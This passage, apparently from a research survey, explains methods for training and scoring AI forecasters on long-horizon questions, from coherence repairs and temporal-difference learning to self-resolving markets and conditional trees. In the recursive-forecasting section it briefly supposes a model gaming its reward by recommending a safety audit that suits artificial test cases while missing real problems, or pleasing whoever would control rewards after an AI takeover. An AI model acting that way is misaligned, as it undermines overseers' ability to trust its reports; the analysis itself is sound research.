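Outcome training therefore made these distant forecasts somewhat more coherent without a consistency loss, but it may not have made them more accurate. The mixed results may come from a general tendency to give lower probabilities to specific claims. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to P, 0.6 to Q, 0.55 to "P and Q" and 0.5 to "not P". The conjunction is too high, because it can't be more likely than P. If training lowers these forecasts to 0.4, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, the conjunction becomes coherent, but P and "not P" now add up to only 0.8. This tendency could produce both the gain on conjunctions and the loss on negations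 without the model learning anything about 2028. The published averages don't show the direction of the negation errors, so this explanation is a guess.

Other tests in the paper used questions with known answers. OpenForecaster-8B became better calibrated on three benchmarks of factual knowledge and reasoning, none of which involve forecasting. This is good evidence that improvements in calibration can carry over to questions unlike those in training.

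However, training on 20,000 short-answer questions didn't improve forecasts on yes-or-no Metaculus questions, and training on 20,000 yes-or-no questions did little for short-answer ones. Because the gains depended on answer format, they may also depend on time horizon, in which case training on questions about next month might not improve forecasts about 2050.

Training on flawed questions can also worsen a model's forecasts on other questions, because the same weights produce them all. More than 40% of the machine-written questions that passed the first checks still contained their own answers. When the researchers trained on 30,000 unfiltered questions, the model's forecasts got worse, perhaps because it had learned to look for leaked answers. *Curating the Future*, a 2026 version of the paper, likewise reports that training directly on the uncurated questions lowers performance.

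### Accuracy at longer horizons

To test whether training on early outcomes improves later forecasts, researchers would need to train a model only on questions that resolve soon and score it on questions that resolve much later. Existing experiments come close to this in several ways, but none matches it exactly.

Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026), a guest post by the forecasting company Mantic, describes training gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this event occur before this date?" The reward was again based on the Brier score. On new Metaculus questions, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. The post doesn't test coherence or break down the gain by horizon.

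In Mantic's design, early outcomes could plausibly change later forecasts. The model describes a curve for when the event will next happen, built from several scenarios, and software uses the curve to calculate the probability for the deadline. A curve with only one scenario and a constant 10% chance each year gives the event a 65% chance of happening within ten years. If one-year outcomes teach the model to use 5% instead, the ten-year forecast falls to 40%.

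A curve with several scenarios can separate near-term forecasts from long-term ones. For example, if one scenario can begin only after 2035, outcomes from 2026 don't test its timing. The model also produces a new curve for each question, so its answers for two deadlines can still conflict.

*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports gains by forecast horizon. A model was trained to search for news and forecast 1,028 events from Polymarket. One version was trained on each event at a single date, and another at several dates before the event resolved, for 3,965 forecasts in all. Both learned from the final outcomes. The table shows how much lower the second version's Brier score was on new events, using Brier's original scale from 0 to 2.

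| Time left before the event resolved | Advantage of practicing at several dates |
|---|---|
| Less than 3 days | 0.017 |
| 3 to 7 days | 0.035 |
| 7 to 14 days | 0.051 |
| More than 14 days | 0.072 |

The advantage was largest for the earliest forecasts, which is encouraging. But both versions were trained on early dates as well as late ones, so the result doesn't show that skill at short horizons carries over to long ones. The category for the earliest forecasts, "more than 14 days," is also far short of 25 years.

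Another test by Ye and colleagues helps identify what the model learned. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained model's Brier score was about 0.06 lower. With no articles, it was still 0.035 lower. The articles the trained model found were also more useful, but they improved other models' scores by only 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the benefit therefore came from turning information into probabilities, and some of it needed no news. The part that needed no news seems the most likely to help with distant questions, because today's news often contains little about them.

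In the same study, Ye and colleagues retrained their starting model with OpenForecaster's method. The Brier score worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on one set of questions and improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on another, though the uncertainty ranges overlap in both cases. OpenForecaster's method trains a model on articles chosen in advance, so the model does not search during training. After training, it used an average of 8.3 search and reading steps per forecast, down from 12.4. Ye and colleagues suggest that this limited its gains.

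Short-horizon results can also be a poor guide to which model forecasts best at long horizons. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026), a trained model with 30 billion parameters scored 56.4 on short horizons and 52.3 on long ones, while GLM-5.3 scored 48.9 and 57.4 (higher is better). Anyone who chose between them on short-horizon results would have picked the weaker long-horizon forecaster. Because these are different models, the comparison doesn't measure how much training helped at each horizon.

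### ArbitrageForecaster: repairs without outcomes

ArbitrageForecaster, the repair system that Paleka and colleagues built, is a useful contrast because it uses no outcomes and does not change the model's weights. Any improvement must come from information already in the model's answers. The system handles each question in three steps.

1. It writes one or more linked questions, such as the negation.
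2. It asks the model, here GPT-4o-mini, for a separate forecast on each.
3. It finds the coherent forecasts that would earn an arbitrageur the largest guaranteed profit, and returns the one for the original question.

Suppose the model gives a question a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6, so that the second forecast implies 0.4 for the question. The repair averages the log-odds of 0.5 and 0.4, which gives about 0.449. When the repair applies several rules in turn, it gives the running forecast more weight at each step to account for the questions already used.

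The repaired forecasts can still be incoherent, because the system repairs each question using a different group. If three successive rewordings of a question get 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the first becomes about 0.55 and the second about 0.65. The researchers therefore also repaired the repaired forecasts, up to four times. One round with all ten rules takes 49 calls to a language model per question, so four nested rounds would take 49⁴, or nearly 6 million, at a cost of about $2,500. The researchers tested only a few combinations.

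The table shows results after four rounds on questions drawn from news articles. The rounds were nested except in the last row, where the system applied the same rule four times in sequence with new linked questions.

| Rule used in the repair | Violations of that rule | Average violations of all ten rules | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
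| Rewording | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and rewording | 0.036 → 0.003 and 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Combining conditional forecasts | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Every repair greatly reduced violations of the rules it used. But repairing negations made the forecasts less accurate and increased violations of other rules, from 0.006 to 0.035 for conjunctions. Paleka and colleagues had hoped that the repair with conditional forecasts would bring broader improvements, because it adjusts each forecast based on a related question. It lowered violations of all ten rules and slightly improved the Brier score, but they concluded that gains in accuracy and on rules the repair did not use were not reliable.

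Each repair improves the total logarithmic score of the linked forecasts however the questions resolve, but the system keeps only one of those forecasts. If GPT-4o-mini judges negated questions less well, as GPT-5.1 did in the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, using its forecasts on them could easily make the original forecast worse. Rewordings are safer because averaging several answers to the same question tends to cancel random errors. That probably explains the improvement from 0.185 to 0.175, so even a real gain in accuracy after a coherence repair needn't involve any information from resolved questions.

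### Why coherent models tend to be accurate

Coherence seems to matter more in comparisons between models. Across the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested, overall coherence violations correlated with Brier scores at 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. Violations of the rule that the probability of "P and Q" equals the probability of P times that of "Q given P" correlated more strongly, at 0.69 to 0.92. The correlation for negation violations was inconsistent. On the arbitrage measure, it was 0.60 for questions from forecasting platforms and −0.36 for questions from news articles.

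Andrews and Sarkar found an even closer relationship in their stock forecasts. They ranked 15 models by coherence and by accuracy, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91. The models differed far more in coherence than in accuracy. Average guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.002 to 0.2 per dollar staked, while Brier scores ranged from 0.1966 to 0.2157.

Paleka and colleagues see general ability as part of the explanation, but it could produce this pattern by itself. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes about how events are related and also knows more about the events. If ability had a correlation of 0.95 with coherence and 0.96 with accuracy, and nothing else connected coherence and accuracy, their correlation in a simple linear model would be 0.95 × 0.96, or about 0.91. No forecast would have to influence any other, and making one model more coherent would leave its accuracy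 unchanged.

For comparison, Paleka and colleagues looked at error rates on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. These correlated with the Brier scores at only 0.38 and 0.55, so coherence was usually the better guide to forecasting skill. But MMLU doesn't measure skill at reasoning about probabilities, which could improve both coherence and accuracy.

Memorization is another possible common cause. Several models in Andrews and Sarkar's comparison had training data that extended past the dates of the stock returns. A model that remembered those returns would be both accurate and perfectly coherent.

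Incoherence also raises the Brier score directly. For the least coherent model, with an average guaranteed profit of 0.1994, moving to the nearest coherent forecasts would lower the average Brier score over the 14 events by at least 0.1994²/14, or about 0.0028. That is about 15% of the gap between the best and worst models' scores. For the most coherent model, the minimum reduction is less than a millionth. This part of the correlation is a real benefit of coherence, but it too requires no information from outcomes.

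A model's coherence score depends partly on how the questions are asked, so it can change sharply while the model's knowledge stays the same. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in one query, its incoherence almost disappeared. When they added an irrelevant note, such as the requester's gut feeling that the probability was around 70%, its incoherence rose, in some cases about tenfold.

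### An experiment to separate the two channels

A direct test would start with a model whose training data ends early in 2025. The early questions would resolve within three months of that cutoff, and the linked late questions at least a year after it. Researchers would already know all the answers but would train only on the early ones and keep the late ones for scoring. They would train four versions of the model, all with the same proximity term. The Brier scores below are invented to show the calculation.

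| Average Brier score on late questions | No consistency loss | Consistency loss |
|---|---|---|
| No early outcomes | 0.200 | 0.196 |
| Early outcomes | 0.190 | 0.180 |

Training on outcomes alone improves the score by 0.010, which must come through shared weights. Training with the consistency loss alone improves it by 0.004. If the two effects simply added up, the version with both would score 0.186, so its score of 0.180 would be evidence that the links help carry outcome information to the late questions. An untrained model that reads the early answers in its prompt would also be a useful comparison, since telling a model what happened may work better than either kind of training.

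Questions about 2050 need a different test, because nobody can score them yet. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same early questions but reverse a random half of the recorded answers in one copy. Any consistent difference between the copies' late forecasts would then come from those answers. Researchers could compare this difference on two groups of late questions. One group would be logically linked to the early questions but about different subjects, and the other would be similar in subject and wording but have no logical link. Shared weights should mainly change forecasts on the similar questions. If forecasts on the linked questions change much more when the loss includes the links than when it doesn't, the consistency loss is passing information from the early answers to those forecasts. This test measures how much the early answers change a forecast about 2050,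 but not whether they make it more accurate.

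## Later forecasts as training targets for earlier ones

Nobody can score a forecast about 2050 yet, but in a year the forecaster can answer the same question again with more news. Several methods score the earlier forecast by how close it came to the later one, and use that score to train or pay the forecaster. They rely on a link between the probabilities a forecaster gives the same event at different times.

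In the fusion example, the forecaster gives L, fusion supplying a tenth of some country's electricity in 2050, a probability of 0.25. Once S, the question about an early plant, resolves, this forecast will move to 0.6 (with probability 0.3) or 0.1 (with probability 0.7). The average later forecast is 0.25, the same as today's. In general,

today's forecast = the value expected today for tomorrow's forecast.

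Probability theorists call a sequence with this property a martingale. The forecasts of a coherent forecaster who plans to update by conditionalization always form one. The forecasts can still change a lot, but the forecaster can't expect them to rise or fall on average. For example, someone who expects to give a probability of 0.40 next year has no reason to give 0.25 now.

The expectation uses the forecaster's own probabilities, so even a badly informed forecaster can satisfy the equation. Over many questions, though, predictable changes suggest a problem with the forecasts. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) looked for such changes in language models' reasoning. It used a second model to rate the belief expressed at the start and end of each answer, then measured how well the starting belief predicted the change. If beliefs that start at 0.2 end at 0.14 on average, and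 beliefs that start at 0.8 end at 0.86, the slope of the change against the starting belief is 0.12/0.6 = 0.2. For a martingale, the slope would be zero.

They found positive slopes across many models and prompts, on forecasting questions, moral and political disputes, and reviews of scientific papers. The models tended to become more confident in whatever they had first leaned towards, and larger slopes were associated with worse Brier scores. The test doesn't detect all violations. For example, if every forecast rose by 0.1, the slope would be zero even though the change is predictable. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) cites an earlier study by Falck and colleagues in which language models also violated the martingale property on simulated data.

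### Temporal-difference learning

Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, analyzed a way to learn from the changes between successive forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives Saturday a 50% chance of rain on Monday and a 75% chance on Tuesday. Conventional training waits until Saturday and then raises or lowers the forecast for days like Monday, depending on whether it rained. Temporal-difference learning raises it on Tuesday. In its simplest form, the rule is

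new forecast = old forecast + α × (next forecast − old forecast),

where α sets the size of the step. The last forecast before the question resolves moves towards the outcome instead.

Suppose a model forecasts one question at four dates, all four forecasts start at 0.5, and the question resolves yes. With α set to 0.5, each pass through the recorded chain moves every forecast halfway towards the value the next one had when the pass began.

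| After pass | First forecast | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.563 | 0.750 | 0.938 |
| 4 | 0.531 | 0.656 | 0.844 | 0.969 |

The outcome takes four passes to affect the first forecast, which rises to about 0.91 after ten. Training all four forecasts directly on the outcome would have moved each of them to 0.75 in the first pass. But no proximity term holds these forecasts back, so distance from the outcome delays its influence without weakening it. Sutton notes that if the forecasts were updated from last to first, the outcome would affect the first forecast in a single pass, although this means waiting for the outcome.

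A later forecast can be a better training target than the outcome, even when the outcome is available. Sutton imagines a board game with a position that players know is bad because it has led to a loss 90% of the time. In one game, a new position leads to the bad one, but the player happens to win. Training on the outcome would treat the new position as a winning one. Temporal-difference learning would give it a value near 0.1, which is more sensible because the bad position's value summarizes many games and the win was mostly luck.

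The advantage also appeared in an experiment. A walker started in the middle of a row of five positions and stepped left or right at random until leaving the row. The task was to learn the probability of leaving on the right from each position, using ten recorded walks. Sutton repeated this with 100 sets of walks. When training continued until the forecasts stopped changing, the rule above gave the most accurate probabilities and training on outcomes gave the least accurate. With only one pass through the walks, that rule alone was too slow, and the best method was a compromise that also passed part of each change back to earlier forecasts.

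These results assume that a position contains everything relevant to what happens next. If the bad position always led to a win when players reached it from the new one, temporal-difference learning would give the new position the wrong value. Sutton's proof that the forecasts converge to the right values also requires every walk to end eventually.

A question about 2050 hasn't resolved, so its own chain of forecasts contains no outcome. Outcomes from other chains that share its later stages can still inform it. For example, a model might have learned from older energy technologies how often a first commercial plant leads to widespread use. If the first commercial fusion plant opens in 2029, the model's forecast at that point can draw on those outcomes, and training can then move its 2026 forecasts toward the 2029 one. The accuracy of the result depends on how closely fusion's later stages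 resemble those of the older technologies.

### Recursive forecasting

Arun's proposal, recursive forecasting, uses a similar chain for a different purpose. It assumes that a model can already forecast well but cares only about rewards it will receive soon. Such a model has no reason to try hard on a question that resolves in three months. So the developers divide the three months into steps that each bring a quick reward. For an election on November 7, the steps would be as follows.

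1. On August 7, they ask the model to predict the answer it will give on September 7.
2. On September 7, they ask it to predict its October 7 answer. They reward the August answer according to how close it came to this one.
3. On October 7, they ask who will win, and use the answer to reward the September one.
4. On November 7, they reward the October answer according to the election result.

The argument for honest answers works backwards from the election. In October, under a proper scoring rule, the model does best by reporting its real probability. In September, it does best by reporting the October forecast it expects, which by the martingale property equals its real probability in September. The same reasoning applies in August. If the August model could predict a mistake in the September answer, training would reward the September model for avoiding it, provided that model could detect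 the mistake equally well.

A reader of *higher order forecasts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested a similar chain for human forecasters, who may lose interest in a market that won't pay until 2050. Each year they would predict the following year's forecast.

Arun describes several conditions for the method to work. The final reward has to depend on what actually happens, since otherwise the model could give any answers that agreed with its later ones. Developers must also keep control of the rewards until the final one is given. This rules out questions such as whether AI systems will take over, because a forecaster might try to please whoever would control the rewards afterwards. Developers also need a sound way to measure the outcome. If they ask which safety audit will work best and measure success on artificial test cases, the model has reason to recommend an audit that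 suits those cases, even if that audit would miss real problems.

The forecast also shouldn't influence the event. In one of Arun's scenarios, several AI companies ask the model whether their competitors will continue to release models cautiously. The model predicts a race, each company speeds up in response, and the forecast comes true. Finally, the model has to believe that the developers will give the promised rewards at least some of the time.

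A reader of Arun's post on LessWrong proposed the simpler alternative of training on events that happened after the model's training data ended. An older collection of training text would allow horizons of several years. This method gives direct outcomes for every forecast, so it seems preferable wherever the horizon is short enough. A 25-year horizon would require training text that ends around 2000, and much less text is available from before then.

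### How a constant bias grows along the chain

Some errors enter the chain only once. If the model knows little about elections, its October forecast will be poor, but adding more steps before October needn't make the August forecast any worse. A preference for optimistic answers can enter at every step. Arun represents it by adding a bonus to the reward that grows in proportion to the forecast. Suppose the bonus is βp for a forecast p, and the model expects the next answer to be m on average. Its best answer is then

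- m + β/2 under the Brier score
- m + βp(1 − p) under the logarithmic score.

Under the Brier score, each step adds the same amount, so the bias grows linearly. Under the logarithmic score, a small forecast grows by roughly the same percentage at each step, so Arun describes the growth as exponential. This growth slows as the forecast approaches 1, because p(1 − p) shrinks.

Exponential growth sounds worse, but the table shows the opposite for an event with a real probability of 0.02 when β is 0.1.

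| Number of forecasts in the chain | First forecast, Brier score | First forecast, logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.022 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.055 |

Since p(1 − p) never exceeds 0.25, each step adds at most half as much under the logarithmic score as under the Brier score for the same β. The logarithmic score penalizes raising a forecast from 0.02 to 0.07 much more than the Brier score does, which penalizes it only mildly.

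Training can correct this kind of bias, because each forecast is higher than the next one on average and loses reward for it. A bias that is the same at every date is much harder to correct. If all the forecasts are 0.1 too high, they agree with each other, and only the final comparison with the actual outcome reveals the error.

### A later forecast as the label

In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) compare three possible training labels for a December 2023 question about whether SpaceX would launch a spacecraft into orbit and return it by June 2024. The first is the outcome, which they record as yes on March 14. But training a model to predict a probability of 1 would teach it that success had been certain in December. The other two are market forecasts, one from December and one from February, after a report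 on early tests.

Suppose the tests had a 0.6 chance of going well, and SpaceX had a 0.8 chance of success if they did and a 0.3 chance if they didn't. The right forecast in December was 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60. An accurate February forecast would be 0.8 or 0.3, depending on the tests, and the outcome is 1 or 0. All three labels average 0.60 over many such cases, but the outcome varies most.

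Real forecasts also contain errors. Suppose December forecasts are always 0.15 too high and February forecasts 0.10 too high. The next table shows the expected squared error when we estimate the right answer, 0.60, by averaging one kind of label over several independent cases.

| Similar cases | December forecast | February forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0225 | 0.0700 | 0.2400 |
| 10 | 0.0225 | 0.0160 | 0.0240 |
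| 100 | 0.0225 | 0.0106 | 0.0024 |

Each label is best in one row. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with several kinds of forecasting error. The February forecast did particularly well when forecasters were bad at predicting the test results, because by February they no longer had to predict them. The simulation only averages labels to estimate one probability, so it doesn't show that a language model trained on those labels would forecast better.

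The February forecast is useful even when there is no outcome. If no market covers the question, Lee and colleagues suggest using the model's own later forecast as the training target for its earlier one. They would also do this for questions without clear resolution rules, such as whether ChatGPT improved English teaching.

A second December forecast by the same model would add no new information. If the label equals the forecast, their squared difference is zero and training doesn't change the model. Averaging several December forecasts can reduce random noise, but it can't add the information in the test report. By February, the model can read that report and compare its new forecast with the old one.

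The later forecast helps only if the model interprets the new information correctly. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) gave versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 either the latest news item about a question or all the items since an earlier date. The models did not consistently improve with the longer history, and two of the larger ones often became worse at moving their forecasts in the right direction.

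A forecast from the same date can be a useful training target when it comes from a better-informed source. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, trained small models on 512 unresolved Polymarket questions, with the current market price as the target. A model with 1.5 billion parameters came closer to market prices than the much larger Claude Sonnet 3.5. This shows that the small model learned to imitate the market, but not that it forecast outcomes better than Claude did.

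Levy argues that prices are better targets than outcomes because outcomes are so noisy, and tests this on school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. One condition used the answer as the label. Another used a label of 100 or 0, drawn at random so that an answer of 40 gave 100 in 40% of cases. Of the two runs with random labels, one ended up closer to the model trained on exact answers and the other closer to a model rewarded only for correct formatting. Levy's experiments with real outcomes were less successful, but they used different questions and a different source of information, so they don't isolate the effect of the label.

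Other recent experiments collect forecasts over time but still train on outcomes. In one version of Ye and colleagues' experiment, the model kept notes from one date to the next, but training did not reward it for writing notes that improved later forecasts. The researchers leave adding such a reward to future work. *Future-as-Label* (2026) also trains only on realized outcomes. Neither experiment tests whether a language model's own later forecasts can replace missing outcomes.

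### Small disagreements and large errors

The main objection to such training comes from reinforcement learning, where programs estimate the total reward they can expect from a given situation. Under the Bellman equation, each estimate should equal the next reward plus the expected value of the next estimate, usually discounted for delay. The Bellman error is the difference between the two sides. For a chain of forecasts without intermediate rewards or discounting, it is the difference between a forecast and the expected next forecast.

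*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) shows that the Bellman error can be small even when the estimates are badly wrong, because errors in the same direction cancel. Suppose the right probability for L is 0.25 now and, after S resolves, will be either 0.6 (with probability 0.3) or 0.1 (with probability 0.7). A forecaster who gives 0.45 now, and would later give 0.8 or 0.3, is always 0.2 too high. But 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45, so the Bellman error is zero. A better forecaster who gives the correct 0.25 now, and would later give 0.65 or 0.15, has a Bellman error of 0.05.

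The errors can also add up. The first forecast's error is the sum of the expected disagreements at every step, including the last forecast's comparison with the actual outcome. In a chain of 25 yearly forecasts, disagreements averaging 0.01 in the same direction would leave the first forecast off by 0.25.

The Bellman equation guarantees correct estimates only if it holds exactly in every situation that could arise. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that when the data leave out some of those situations, infinitely many wrong sets of estimates can fit the data exactly. Their simplest example has one recorded step between two situations and no record of what follows the second, so an error in the second estimate can match any error in the first.

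Questions about 2050 have the same gap. Forecasts of 0.9 this year and next year agree, but so do forecasts of 0.1, and there is no outcome yet to show which pair is better. More yearly forecasts don't help unless something connects them to an outcome, such as a series of forecasts on a resolved question about a similar technology.

### Changing one forecast or both

Leemon Baird's 1995 residual method reduces the disagreement between an earlier forecast and a later one by adjusting both to minimize the squared Bellman error directly. Temporal-difference learning changes only the earlier forecast, like the one-way updates that block the gradient on one side of a link.

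In Sutton's game, suppose the new position starts with an estimate of 0.5 and the familiar bad one with 0.1. The one-way rule moves the new position's estimate towards 0.1. If nothing else constrained the estimates, the residual method would bring both to 0.3, moving the familiar position away from a value based on long experience.

Fujimoto and colleagues used five simulated robots to compare how well the residual method and a one-way method, fitted Q-evaluation, estimate a given controller's performance. Some of the data came from that controller and some from versions that took random actions, so it missed many situations the original controller would reach. The table shows the results for a humanoid robot. The value error is the average distance from the true value, as a share of the average true value.

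| Source of the data | Residual method: squared Bellman error | Residual method: value error | One-way method: squared Bellman error | One-way method: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The controller itself | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| 10% random actions | 0.53 | 0.69 | 137.83 | 0.03 |
| 50% random actions | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

When half the actions were random, the one-way method's squared Bellman error was almost 7,000 times the residual method's, but its value estimates were about six times as accurate. The one-way method had the smaller value error on all five robots whenever the data included random actions. The residual method could satisfy the Bellman equation by changing the later estimates, without necessarily making them accurate.

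Another problem with real events is that even a perfect forecast should change when news arrives. Fujimoto and colleagues avoided this by using simulations without randomness. In the fusion example, moving from 0.25 to 0.6 or 0.1 gives an average squared change of 0.3 × 0.35² + 0.7 × 0.15² = 0.0525. A residual method that is given only one later forecast per question can reduce this by pulling 0.6 and 0.1 closer together, which amounts to ignoring the news. The one-way method doesn't change the later forecasts.

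Fujimoto and colleagues prove that a round of one-way training lowers the largest error in the data only if the later estimates it uses as targets are accurate enough. When the data don't cover the next situation, the model has to generalize correctly while still learning, and earlier studies found that the estimates could diverge.

### Markets that pay by a later report

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that scores forecasts against the final forecast instead of the outcome. Participants arrive one at a time, see the earlier forecasts and report their own. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability. Each earlier participant then earns the amount by which their report improved the market's expected logarithmic score, calculated as if the final report were the true probability.

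For example, suppose a participant moves the forecast from 0.40 to 0.50. If the final report is 0.70, the payment is

0.7 × ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.3 × ln(0.5/0.6), or about 0.10.

If the final report is 0.20, the participant loses about 0.10.

By the martingale property, a participant who reports honestly, and whom the others believe, expects the final report to equal their own forecast on average. But participants are also tempted to exaggerate, because later participants learn from their reports and agreement on a confident forecast pays more than agreement on an uncertain one. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore pay the last k participants a flat fee and score each of the others only against a report at least k places later. By then, enough new evidence has arrived to outweigh any one person's exaggeration. Their bound on one person's influence shrinks by a fixed fraction with each additional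 participant. If that fraction is 10%, it takes 44 participants to cut the bound to 1% of its original size.

Under these rules, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by deviating while everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that participants are fully rational, start from the same prior, and each have private evidence that is independent of the others' given the true answer. Another equilibrium is for everyone to repeat the same forecast whatever they know, but Srinivasan and colleagues consider it less plausible because nobody improves on the previous report, so nobody earns anything. They haven't yet tested the market with real participants.

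In this market, all the information comes from participants' private knowledge, which may include the results of earlier resolved questions. The payments can't reveal an error in the beliefs that all participants start with. This is a serious limitation for AI forecasters, because copies of one language model that read the same news have almost no independent evidence. Their final report could contain the same mistake as their first.

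## Which early questions say most about a late one

Training an earlier forecast on a later one helps only if something informative happens between the two. Thousands of questions about energy, politics and technology will resolve over the next few years. Most of the answers will barely affect a sensible forecast about fusion in 2050, so anyone who wants to improve that forecast using early outcomes has to choose which questions to ask.

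### The expected change in the late forecast

We can compare early questions by how far their answers would move the late forecast. A coherent forecaster's upward and downward moves cancel on average, so we square them before averaging. In the fusion example, the answer to S will move the forecast for L from 0.25 to either 0.6 or 0.1, and the expected squared change is 0.0525, as calculated earlier.

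The variance of L is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. This is also the expected Brier score for a forecast of 0.25, if 0.25 is the right probability. Learning the answer to S lowers that expected score by the expected squared change in the forecast, 0.0525, to 0.135. This removes 0.0525/0.1875, or 28%, of L's variance.

If an early plant would instead raise L only to 0.27, a no must lower it to about 0.241, since the overall forecast is still 0.25. The expected squared change is then about 0.00017, or 0.09% of the variance. A yes moves the forecast 17.5 times less than before, and because the measure uses the squared change, the answer is about 306 times less informative.

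The probability of S matters too, because

expected squared change = [P(S)/(1 − P(S))] × [P(L given S) − P(L)]².

If S had only a 3% chance of happening but would still raise the probability of L from 0.25 to 0.6, learning whether S happened would remove 2% of L's variance. Dramatic events often make poor early questions because they are unlikely.

### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find informative early questions by interviewing experts. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested this method on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 specialists in AI or existential risk and three superforecasters, people with outstanding records in short-term forecasting. Each interview lasted about an hour and usually went as follows.

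1. The interviewee gave a probability for extinction caused by AI by 2100.
2. They listed events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, such as 2030, and would raise that probability a lot.
3. They chose the best event and gave a new probability for extinction, assuming that the event had happened.
4. They repeated the second and third steps for later dates.

The answers form a conditional tree, a diagram whose branches show how each event would change the probability of extinction. The researchers turned the suggested events into 75 questions with precise resolution rules. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, then about 20 minutes on each one in a smaller set. They gave a probability for the early event and another for extinction if it happened. If the product of the two exceeded the forecaster's overall probability of extinction, the answers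 were incoherent and the survey software prompted the forecaster to revise them.

McCaslin and colleagues scored each question by the share of uncertainty about extinction that its answer would remove on average. They measured uncertainty by entropy instead of variance, so the score is the mutual information between that question and the extinction question, as a percentage of its maximum. On this scale, S in the fusion example would score about 24% and the weak version about 0.08%.

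The superforecasters also rated ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison scored higher than all ten. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Among later questions they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

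Even so, most of the scores were low. The table also includes ratings from 11 specialists who were worried about AI, each of whom rated only some of the questions. They put the probability of extinction at about 17% on average, compared with 0.25% for the superforecasters.

| Early question | Resolves by | Superforecasters | Worried specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel or the internet | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
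| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| AI systems buy over $1 million of goods or services a year on their own | 2030 | 0.02% | 0.98% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system because it sought power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| No AI system is both highly capable and aligned with human aims | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |

The superforecasters' highest score, 6.34%, went to a question about whether AI would accidentally kill more than a million people by 2050 without an effective response.

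One superforecaster accounts for most of the 3.55% in the first row. They gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, which gives a score of 25%. The other seven scores averaged about 0.5%. Measured by variance, which is less sensitive to changes in small probabilities, this superforecaster's answers would score about 5%.

The specialists rated the later questions as much more informative. Questions resolving between 2040 and 2070 averaged 5.9%, against 0.63% for those resolving by 2030 (p = 0.043). The superforecasters' ratings showed no clear difference of this kind. If the specialists are right, waiting for the most informative answers would leave much less time to use them.

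Several questions that are each modestly informative can be more informative together. Seven superforecasters considered every combination of answers to four high-scoring questions. If all four events happened, the forecasters would raise their average probability of extinction almost elevenfold, and if none did, they would cut it to about a third of its original value. Such combinations have to be rated directly, because two early questions may provide much of the same information.

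Quick judgments were a poor way to find the best questions. Before the specialists' survey, colleagues who knew the specialists' views well picked out promising questions. But the question about AI purchases, which the researchers drew at random from the low-rated half, ranked second among the specialists' questions for 2030.

All these scores depend on conditional forecasts that no outcome has tested. A high score therefore identifies a question whose answer would change the forecasters' minds, whether or not it should. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, as questions resolve in 2030, whether the forecasters update as they expected to.

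### Estimating the link from past cases

Economists often face the same problem with better data. A government may want to know how a training program affects employment over nine years, but have results for only the first few months. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, estimate the long-term effect by combining two datasets. One is an experiment that records who received the program and what happened soon afterwards. The other is a set of older records of both early and long-term outcomes, which need not show who received any program.

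The method has three steps.

1. Use the older records to predict the long-term outcome from the early outcomes and people's background characteristics.
2. Apply that prediction, called the surrogate index, to everyone in the experiment.
3. Compare the average prediction for people who received the program with the average for those who did not.

Suppose smaller classes raise reading scores by 4 points and math scores by 3. In older school records, each extra reading point is associated with a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher, and each extra math point is associated with a rate 1 percentage point higher. The estimated effect on graduation is 4 × 0.5 + 3 × 1 = 5 percentage points.

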